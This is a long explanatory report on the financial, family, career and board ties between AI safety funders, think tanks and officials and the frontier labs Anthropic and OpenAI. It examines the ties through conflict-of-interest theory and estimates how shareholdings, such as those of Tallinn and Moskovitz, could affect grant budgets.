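# Financial and personal ties between AI safety policy actors and frontier AI companies

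## Who are the people and organisations involved, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

Over the past decade, a fairly small set of funders, think tanks, researchers and officials has urged governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that it could cause a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of these people have ties to the companies that the rules would apply to, especially Anthropic and OpenAI. Some hold shares in these companies. Others used to work for them, have friends or relatives among their executives, or earn a salary ultimately funded by one of their investors.

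In October 2023, Politico made the case against these ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It traced the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with links to both companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, rejected the charge. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about what "conflict of interest" means.

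### The companies, the funders and the policy bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015, and Sam Altman runs it. Its best-known product is ChatGPT. In 2021, former OpenAI executive Dario Amodei founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with his sister Daniela and others.

Of the funders, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, has the most links to both labs. It compares causes and recommends grants. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. The two organisations are legally separate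 but close in practice. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with her. Coefficient Giving's profile page *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. According to SCAI's conference biography, *Jaan TALLINN*, he co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, one of them at Cambridge, and was once an investor director of DeepMind, now Google's frontier lab. Fortune (2020) listed him among OpenAI's early backers. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* names him as the funder of a main round worth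 $14–28 million and of three smaller rounds on other themes. One track of the main round invites work on resisting monopolistic practices in advanced AI, which does not fit easily with the idea that safety money simply serves the leading labs.

The money reaches policy through several kinds of organisation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows to spend one or two years in executive agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks, according to a notice posted by Rutgers. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, though both organisations stress that Horizon now runs independently. RAND, a large research institute that studies many subjects besides AI, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)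 opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy and received another $42 million in 2021. RAND and CSET both told Politico that funders have no say in their findings.

METR evaluates frontier models to find out what they can do and what dangers they pose. It relies on donations, some made on the recommendation of Tallinn's fund. METR reports that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

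"Safety-aligned policy actor" is shorthand for the funders, think tanks, advocacy groups, evaluators and officials whose policy work is mainly about severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. RAND and CSET fit only partly, since much of their work is on other topics.

### Why one community supplied so many of them

Effective altruism is a loose movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In an October 2026 explainer, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard traced the movement's ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth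 of their income. Global poverty and farmed animals are still two of the movement's main causes. The third, global catastrophic risk, gained support with longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight in present choices. This third cause was also strongly influenced by the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, although many people around him are.

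Karnofsky connects GiveWell with the AI money. He recalled in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that he met Tuna and Moskovitz in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that an early talk with him, about how easily iodised salt prevents intellectual disability, was a turning point in their giving. GiveWell and Good Ventures then started a joint project, Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei.

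The people who came to fund AI safety knew the people who came to build AI, partly because there were so few of them. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, when, as Tuna told Stanford PACS, the field was small and most people considered the risks speculative. Someone who took the risks seriously could fund research, build the technology in the hope of being more careful than others, or help governments prepare. All of this work drew on the same small group, and some of them did more than one kind. Tallinn donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on making advanced AI safe, and also invested in AI labs. Musk donated to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of existential risk, and then helped found OpenAI.

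Washington had few staff who understood AI, and both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew largely to fill that gap. Tuna says one of the three aims of Coefficient Giving's AI work is to supply trained people for government, universities and civil society.

These ties could have formed without any plan to profit from regulation. It is harder to prove that they changed people's views, because the same worry about AI could lead a person both to take a job at Anthropic and to favour strict rules. Finding that people with ties support such rules would therefore show very little by itself. It would be better to compare them with people who share the worry but have no ties.

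### What a conflict of interest is

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, gave one of the standard definitions: a person has a conflict of interest when he must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine, builds on the work of the political theorist Dennis Thompson and divides the concept into three elements.

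The primary interest is what a professional role exists to serve. For a doctor this is the patient's health and, by extension, for a policy adviser it is sound advice in the public interest. A secondary interest is anything else that might influence the decision. This is usually money, but the chapter also lists career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate in themselves. A conflict of interest is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one, so it exists even if no one's judgement is actually affected.

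People most often miss that the definition concerns a person's situation rather than their motives, which outsiders can rarely check. Levine answered the charge against Open Philanthropy by telling Politico that it was "misguided" to think its staff, funders or grantees had pecuniary motives. He may well be right, but they could still have a conflict of interest. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict Over Conflicts of Interest*, which summarises an argument by Thompson and Archon Fung, treats such replies as a common mistake, partly because officials can deceive themselves about their own motives. Equally, accusers who establish that someone has a conflict of interest have not shown that he did anything wrong.

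*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* describes an engineer who must judge grant proposals that compete with her own. She may favour her own without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she treats her rivals too gently. A conflict of interest makes judgement less reliable, and the direction of the error is hard to predict. An adviser with friends at Anthropic could go easy on the company, or could be harder on it than the evidence warrants in order to look independent.

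The National Academies committee rejected the argument that advice can simply be judged on its merits, without examining conflicts of interest, for two reasons. First, most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only manage to do so after the damage is done. Second, many decisions are close calls, and whether people accept them depends on whether they trust whoever made them. The first reason seems to apply especially clearly to forecasts of catastrophic AI risk, since almost nobody in Congress can check them.

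Conflicts also come in degrees. The committee judges their severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do:

- Influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship gets longer or closer, and as the person has more discretion. Shares in a small biotechnology company before a clinical trial are the committee's example of a strong interest, because the result can multiply their value or destroy it. Shares in a frontier lab whose rules are still unwritten look comparable. Money paid to an individual generally causes more concern than money paid to an institution.
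- Harm grows with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people whom the decision affects, and it shrinks where independent reviewers can hold the decision-maker to account. The reviewers must have no conflicts of their own, a condition that is hard to meet in a field where so many experts know one another.

Conflict-of-interest rules can be too strict. Fung and Thompson cite an education economist whom ethics rules kept from working on federal student loans because she still had student debt, like tens of millions of other Americans. Rules that strict drive away capable people and discredit sensible rules. Writers disagree about apparent conflicts. Davis thinks the appearance of wrongdoing can do as much harm as actual wrongdoing, whereas the National Academies committee distrusts any separate category of "perceived" conflicts because it allows accusations based on uninformed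 suspicion. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers both actual and perceived conflicts.

### Five kinds of tie, direct and indirect

The ties between safety-aligned policy actors and the labs fall into five kinds. Equity means shares, options or any other stake in a company's value. Employment covers past and present jobs and offers of future ones. Family and friendship include marriage, romance and the weaker loyalties between people who have lived or worked together. Funding is grant money that supports a person's post or organisation. Governance seats are places on a company's board or another body with power over it. Even an unpaid seat matters, because a director owes the company loyalty. Coefficient Giving discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards partly for that reason.

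A tie is direct when the person's own household gains or loses money depending on how the company does. For example, a Senate aide might draft safety-testing requirements for frontier models while her husband holds shares from his four years at a frontier lab. If the bill raises the lab's value, the couple become richer.

A tie is indirect when the person's employer or funder stands to gain or lose but the household does not. For example, an analyst might own no shares but hold a think tank post paid for by a foundation that keeps part of its wealth in the same lab. His interest is weaker than the aide's and harder to see. A rule that hurts the lab would cost him nothing today, but it might shrink the foundation's next budget, and he might worry about displeasing the people who renew his grant.

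The distinction between direct and indirect ties covers only financial interests, so it leaves out ties such as friendship with a lab's founder, which may sway a person more than a modest shareholding would. According to the National Academies committee, ethics rules concentrate on finance because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a borderline case for a different reason. He told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy, which would leave his household no richer but could increase the budgets his grantees depend on.

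### Regulatory capture, and two questions

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules, or of their enforcement, to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. *Conflict of Interest*, a legal study, notes that the word "capture" suggests interest groups catching the rule-maker. A conflict of interest concerns one person's judgement, whereas capture concerns the resulting rules, and either can occur without the other. An adviser who owns shares in a lab may recommend something that would seriously harm the lab. A regulator with no ties to anyone may write a rule that suits the companies already leading the market because they supplied most of the information. In AI policy, suspicion of capture has centred on licensing, which critics expect to shut out smaller rivals, though Levine expected it to burden the big labs most.

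Whether ties influenced someone's advice is a separate question from whether the ties were handled properly. Testing for influence requires comparing what people recommended with what the companies wanted, and with what equally worried people without ties recommended. Proper handling depends on whether people disclosed their ties, stayed out of decisions related to them, or sold the holdings that caused the conflict. An official who hides a shareholding has handled the conflict badly even if their advice is excellent. Disclosure also doesn't rule out influence, since a think tank that discloses every grant may still favour its funder.

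## How much money connects safety funders and advocates to the labs?

Safety funders first sent money to the labs, through a grant to OpenAI in 2017 and investments in Anthropic from 2021. Those investments have grown so much that more money may soon flow the other way, from Anthropic shareholders to nonprofits. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, a 1% stake is worth about $15 billion.

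Exact holdings are hard to determine. Most published figures for Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two best-known safety donors with Anthropic shares, are Forbes estimates that other outlets have repeated.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly instalments of $10 million. Good Ventures supplied the money, according to *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, News 24's French version of a 2023 CNBC profile. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares. It gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

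Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it cared more about the partnership than about what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research. He served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that a few leading AI companies and institutes would shape how the technology turned out. It looked for organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top talent, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Gaining some influence over OpenAI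 might therefore be worth more than another research grant, even if the chance of changing anything was small.

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a board seat. It acknowledged that readers would wonder why the grant was so much larger than its other grants in the field, and said that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation before it appeared. In it, Open Philanthropy also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and to Daniela Amodei.

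Good Ventures owned nothing in OpenAI, so a rise in the lab's value would not have increased its grant budget. Open Philanthropy's secondary interest was its reputation. It had made an unusually large grant, betting that it could help steer OpenAI, and it planned to decide after three years whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI". Deciding that it was not would have reflected badly on Open Philanthropy's own judgement. This conflict is real but ordinary, since any funder faces it when reviewing its own grants.

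Tallinn may never have invested in OpenAI. Fortune listed him among OpenAI's early backers in 2020, but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and invested nothing. Semafor's account seems the better evidence because it draws on a 2023 interview with him.

### Anthropic's first investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Pokk's (2021) *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi* in the Estonian business daily Äripäev. Moskovitz also took part. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says he invested "through Open Philanthropy", which is hard to reconcile with later reports that he and Tuna gave a nonprofit a stake they owned themselves. NDTV Profit cites a valuation of about $461 million from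 the data firm PitchBook, whereas Äripäev reports $623 million.

Tallinn invested again in 2022. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites Forbes's estimates that he invested about $60 million in total through his investment company, Metaplanet, and now owns 1.15% of Anthropic. At the offer price of $83 a share, Forbes's estimate puts the stake at $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid. He cannot sell yet because early shareholders must hold their shares for some months after the listing.

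These numbers could be well off. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) reports that estimates of Tallinn's stake differ by billions of euros. In 2025, Tallinn told the paper's startup section only that several funding rounds had considerably reduced Metaplanet's percentage stake in Anthropic.

Before listing, Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rules on major shareholders require a company to name only its directors, its top executives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so an outside investor with around 1% need not be named under those rules. After Anthropic had filed, Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, which draws on CNBC's reporting, still described his exact stake as undisclosed. For Moskovitz, too, the best available figure is an outside estimate.

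Tallinn told Semafor that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care", since an investor less worried about safety might otherwise have taken his place. By 2023 he thought this plan had failed, because the labs he had funded would not publicly support a six-month pause in AI research. He has also said that he can do the most good by investing in AI companies and spending the returns on safety nonprofits, according to an ERR News summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. People familiar with the 2021 investment told CNBC that he had not expected it to be profitable.

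I see no particular reason to doubt this, but Tallinn's tie is still direct, because his own investment company owns the shares. His published list of donations shows about $170 million for AI safety so far, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. If Forbes is right about the stake, a movement of just over 1% in Anthropic's share price now changes his wealth by as much as he has given to the field. For groups that rely on his money, the possible change in future grants is larger than anything they have seen from him.

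The 2022 round also brought in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then among the biggest donors to effective altruism and to work on AI risk. His trading firm, Alameda Research, led the $580 million round, and Fortune puts FTX's investment at $500 million. FTX collapsed that November. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a blog post by a firm that trades in private shares. The estate sold shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay FTX's customers, though that sum may cover only the first of two sales.

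The sale ended the financial tie, so FTX's stake has no bearing on who gains from AI rules today. FTX's collapse shows what can happen to nonprofits that depend on one volatile fortune. Many effective altruism groups lost grants promised by the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, or faced demands to return money they had already received.

None of these investors came close to owning Anthropic. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of it, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). The shares matter to the safety donors mainly as a source of money.

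### The shares that Moskovitz gave away

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle they have not named. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes for this and for two estimates of the stake's size. Forbes put it at $500 million in November 2025 and later said only that it was at most 0.8% of the company.

The two estimates should not be treated as the same. At Anthropic's autumn 2025 valuation of $183 billion (Fortune, 2026), $500 million would be about 0.27% of the company, a third of the later 0.8% ceiling. Forbes may have learned more in the meantime, or it may have stated the most the couple could own. The evidence does not establish that Moskovitz's foundation "has" 0.8% of Anthropic.

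It is also unclear which body holds the shares, although the public statements about them are compatible. Moskovitz has said that they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", which sounds like Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has written that they did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times the couple had transferred their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally.

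Tax filings do not show where the couple's Anthropic shares are held. Good Ventures Foundation reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available return. The return names hundreds of public stocks but groups private equity and venture capital under generic headings, and it does not mention Anthropic. It would look the same whether the foundation held no Anthropic shares or held them through a fund. In any case, a return for 2024 would predate the transfer. If the couple used a different nonprofit, the shares would be in that nonprofit's accounts, where outsiders might not recognise them as the couple's.

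### How a share price becomes a grant budget

In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. At the ceiling of 0.8%, the nonprofit's stake would be worth $7.7 billion. If the valuation then fell by 20%, perhaps because a new law delayed Anthropic's products, the nonprofit would lose $1.5 billion. The smaller stake implied by the $500 million estimate would be worth $2.6 billion, and the same fall would reduce its value by about $500 million.

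Either loss would be large for this field. By mid-2023 Open Philanthropy had made just over $300 million of grants on AI risk, or less than $40 million a year since 2015, according to News 24. Its spending has grown since. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving expected to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the $1.5 billion loss would equal three-quarters of that.

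Foundations usually spend a fraction of their assets each year, so a loss of capital reduces annual grants by less than the amount lost. Berger discussed a model in which the new AI donors spend 10% annually. At that rate, a nonprofit that lost $1.5 billion would have about $150 million less to give each year. That cut would still be around four times Open Philanthropy's average yearly AI grants up to 2023. How much of it would fall on AI policy is unknown. Good Ventures also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and it could protect one cause by cutting more from another.

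Anthropic's stock market listing made the sums larger. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued ("fully diluted"). The table shows what both possible stakes would be worth at three valuations.

| Anthropic's valuation | A stake of 0.8% (Forbes's ceiling) | A stake of 0.27% (implied by the $500 million estimate) | Loss if the price falls 20% |
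|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (private round, May 2026) | $7.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.5 billion or $0.5 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price, November 2026) | $12.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.4 billion or $0.8 billion |
| $1.8 trillion (first day's close, fully diluted) | $14.4 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.9 billion or $1.0 billion |

The last two rows are slightly too high because Anthropic issued more than a billion new shares in the listing and a concurrent private sale, which would have diluted existing holdings by about 7%. Even so, at the offer price, a stake near the ceiling would be worth more than all the assets in Good Ventures Foundation's latest return, and a stake at the lower estimate would be worth about two-fifths of them.

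Shares in large listings often fall by more than 20%. Analysts at Truist, a bank, looked at 32 of the biggest listings ever and found that in more than half, the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in the first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares halved from the offer price, the nonprofit would lose between $2 billion and $6 billion on paper.

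If Moskovitz's account is right, the transfer means that he and Tuna no longer gain personally when Anthropic's value rises. It changed very little for their grantees, however, because Moskovitz had already promised to put any returns into philanthropy. A think tank that hoped for his support already had the same stake in Anthropic's success before the transfer. Nobody can say which grants would grow with the share price, but this indirect tie will last as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares.

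### Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff

Moskovitz's stake is small compared with what people at Anthropic say they will give. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, when Fortune reported the pledge, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. That March, Transformer calculated in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* that the pledges would total $37.8 billion if the company listed at its valuation of $380 billion. By November, KSL's figure was $112 billion.

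The last figure is consistent with the founders' reported shareholdings. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* cites the prospectus as showing that six founders each hold between 240 and 244 million shares. Seven holdings of about that size would be worth about $140 billion at $83 a share, and 80% of that is $112 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

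According to UNN, Anthropic describes the pledges as "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent" with no legal force. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, before taxes and fees, and could legally keep both the proceeds and their remaining shares.

Anthropic itself intends to dedicate 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares to charities with non-voting shares. A charity that receives this stock has a financial interest in the share price at least until it sells. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

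Nobody knows how much of this money will reach groups that work on AI policy. Effective altruism will probably shape much of the giving. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Dario Amodei has signed the movement's 10% pledge. But the money could also go to the movement's poverty and animal charities, which are also preparing for new donors.

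Coefficient Giving is an obvious channel. It advises outside donors as well as Good Ventures, and it invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Transformer also names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers who could direct such money to AI safety. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Longview has given money to its publisher. Some of the money could go to outside evaluators such as METR. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might review it.

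Asked whether Coefficient Giving was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger told Smith that it was "definitely not". He said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through it, since they were a collection of individuals. Yet in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing the prospect of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". That money is for global health and poverty, so it has little to do with AI rules, but it shows that a funder can start to rely on the AI boom before the new donors can sell their shares. A safety group that hires staff in the hope of such donations would be in the same position.

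### What the labs give

OpenAI's philanthropic money is tied to the company by design, because its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns part of it. In September 2025 the board's chairman said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. He also announced a first grant programme of $50 million for public understanding of AI, community innovation and economic opportunity.

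Those themes are not closely related to rules on catastrophic risk, but the foundation has since moved closer to that subject. Berger says one of its big areas is "AI resilience", which Coefficient Giving has also funded heavily. A safety group that takes the foundation's money has a closer tie to a lab than one funded by Moskovitz, whose nonprofit owns less than 1% of Anthropic and does not control it. The foundation could give large sums to safety work, since even 1% of a $100 billion stake is $1 billion.

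The most direct payment from a lab to an advocacy group is Anthropic's gift of $20 million to Public First Action in early 2026. Public First Action campaigns for stronger AI safeguards and has links to three super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. The group could spend it only on educating the public about AI policy and promoting responsible AI. Most news outlets, including Transformer, had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertising.

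Anthropic confirmed the restriction, which neither side had mentioned before, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. The restriction still allows a fair range of spending. Public First Action ran an ad that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and told voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The ad does not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under the tax rules. It is not known whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

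Anthropic's $20 million gift made up a large part of the group's resources. The group's leader, Brad Carson, told the New York Times that he had raised nearly $50 million. If that total includes the gift, Anthropic supplied about two-fifths of it. The group would not tell Transformer whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. At that point the three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million, and public records showed only $50,000 of their money coming from Public First Action.

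People at the labs also fund the safety advocates' opponents. Leading the Future, a rival network of super PACs that supports candidates who favour weaker regulation, claims to have raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

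## Which family, career and board links join the funders, the think tanks and the labs?

Few people have held as many roles in this field as Holden Karnofsky. He has run a funder of AI safety, sat on OpenAI's board, written for a think tank and joined Anthropic's staff, and his wife is Anthropic's president. Several others have held two such roles, sometimes at the same time. A few stood to profit if a lab did well. Most had a tie that is harder to value in money, such as a director's duty to the company or a marriage to someone who advised it.

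### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and he held the board seat that came with the grant until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and the couple lived with her brother Dario while they were engaged, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it was putting products ahead of safety research, and set up Anthropic, a rival company, with Daniela as president.

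Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy, where by October 2023 he had moved from chief executive to director of AI strategy. In 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. There he wrote about "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that if its model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon, it will put certain protections in place before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of such promises at the time. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on that policy, reporting to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

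According to Financial Express, Anthropic's prospectus lists about 241 million shares for Daniela Amodei, a figure that may include options and stock awards. They are worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and she would still have about $4 billion of that if she kept the founders' pledge. Her shares give her husband, Karnofsky, a direct tie to Anthropic. He has had that tie since the company's early days, when he was still helping to decide how Open Philanthropy spent its AI money, though the shares were worth far less then.

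For judging policy advice, his years at Open Philanthropy and Carnegie matter more than his present job. Readers can see the financial interest behind a proposal from an Anthropic employee, but a grant decision or a Carnegie paper looks independent unless they also know about the marriage. This doesn't show that his wife's shares influenced his views, since Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk under him years before Anthropic existed.

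### Directors, couples and colleagues

In October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser was both Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for grants on AI governance and policy and one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy told Politico that month that his tie to Anthropic involved no money. Suppose a think tank had asked him that year to fund a study of whether governments should break up the leading labs. He would have had to consider whether the study served the public while owing loyalty, as a director, to a company it might harm. Even if he had judged the proposal fairly, the applicants would have known about his board seat and might have toned the proposal down before he saw it.

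Muehlhauser's seat seems to have gone to the first director chosen by Anthropic's new trust. Commenters inferred this under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical 2024 forum post.

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. She worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funds almost entirely, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had complained about the paper. Whether or not the comparison was right, Toner had criticised her own company in print. She had also praised a lab whose president was married to Karnofsky, her former boss, which may add to suspicions that the network favours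 Anthropic.

Moskovitz and Altman also had ordinary business ties. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, the year before the OpenAI grant. Politico found that Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Such overlaps are common among Silicon Valley investors, so they are weak evidence about anyone's views on AI policy.

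Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. He had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions since 2012, and Karnofsky advised ARC. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, where she wrote a well-known forecast of when transformative AI might arrive and later led grantmaking on AI safety. In 2023 Christiano became a trustee of Anthropic's trust. An Open Philanthropy grant to a competitor of ARC or a critic of Anthropic could therefore have affected his work without changing the couple's income.

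Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a funder, to Anthropic, a lab. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character, meaning the values and habits the company tries to give its model. He had already written at length about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers, and the new job let him work on that concern at an AI developer.

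Carlsmith's move could have influenced his earlier research only if he already hoped for a job like this one. His team also published its reasoning in detail so that people who distrusted Open Philanthropy could check it. That is a good safeguard in principle, but Carlsmith says the team knew that most of its potential audience would never examine the reasoning that closely.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

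In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but that status alone leaves them accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this works badly when a company can do great harm to people who never deal with it, as a polluting factory does, and that AI may do so on an unprecedented scale. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave part of the power over its board to five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

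Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock called Class T, which carries no claim on profits and generally no vote on ordinary matters but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. They would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

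In April 2026, when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, expressed some doubt in a forum comment. He pointed out that Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, stepped down in May, which left the trust with three of the six directors. He also thought Anthropic had probably counted Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors to reach a majority. If he is right, one of the trust's directors is a founder whom the trust is supposed to help oversee.

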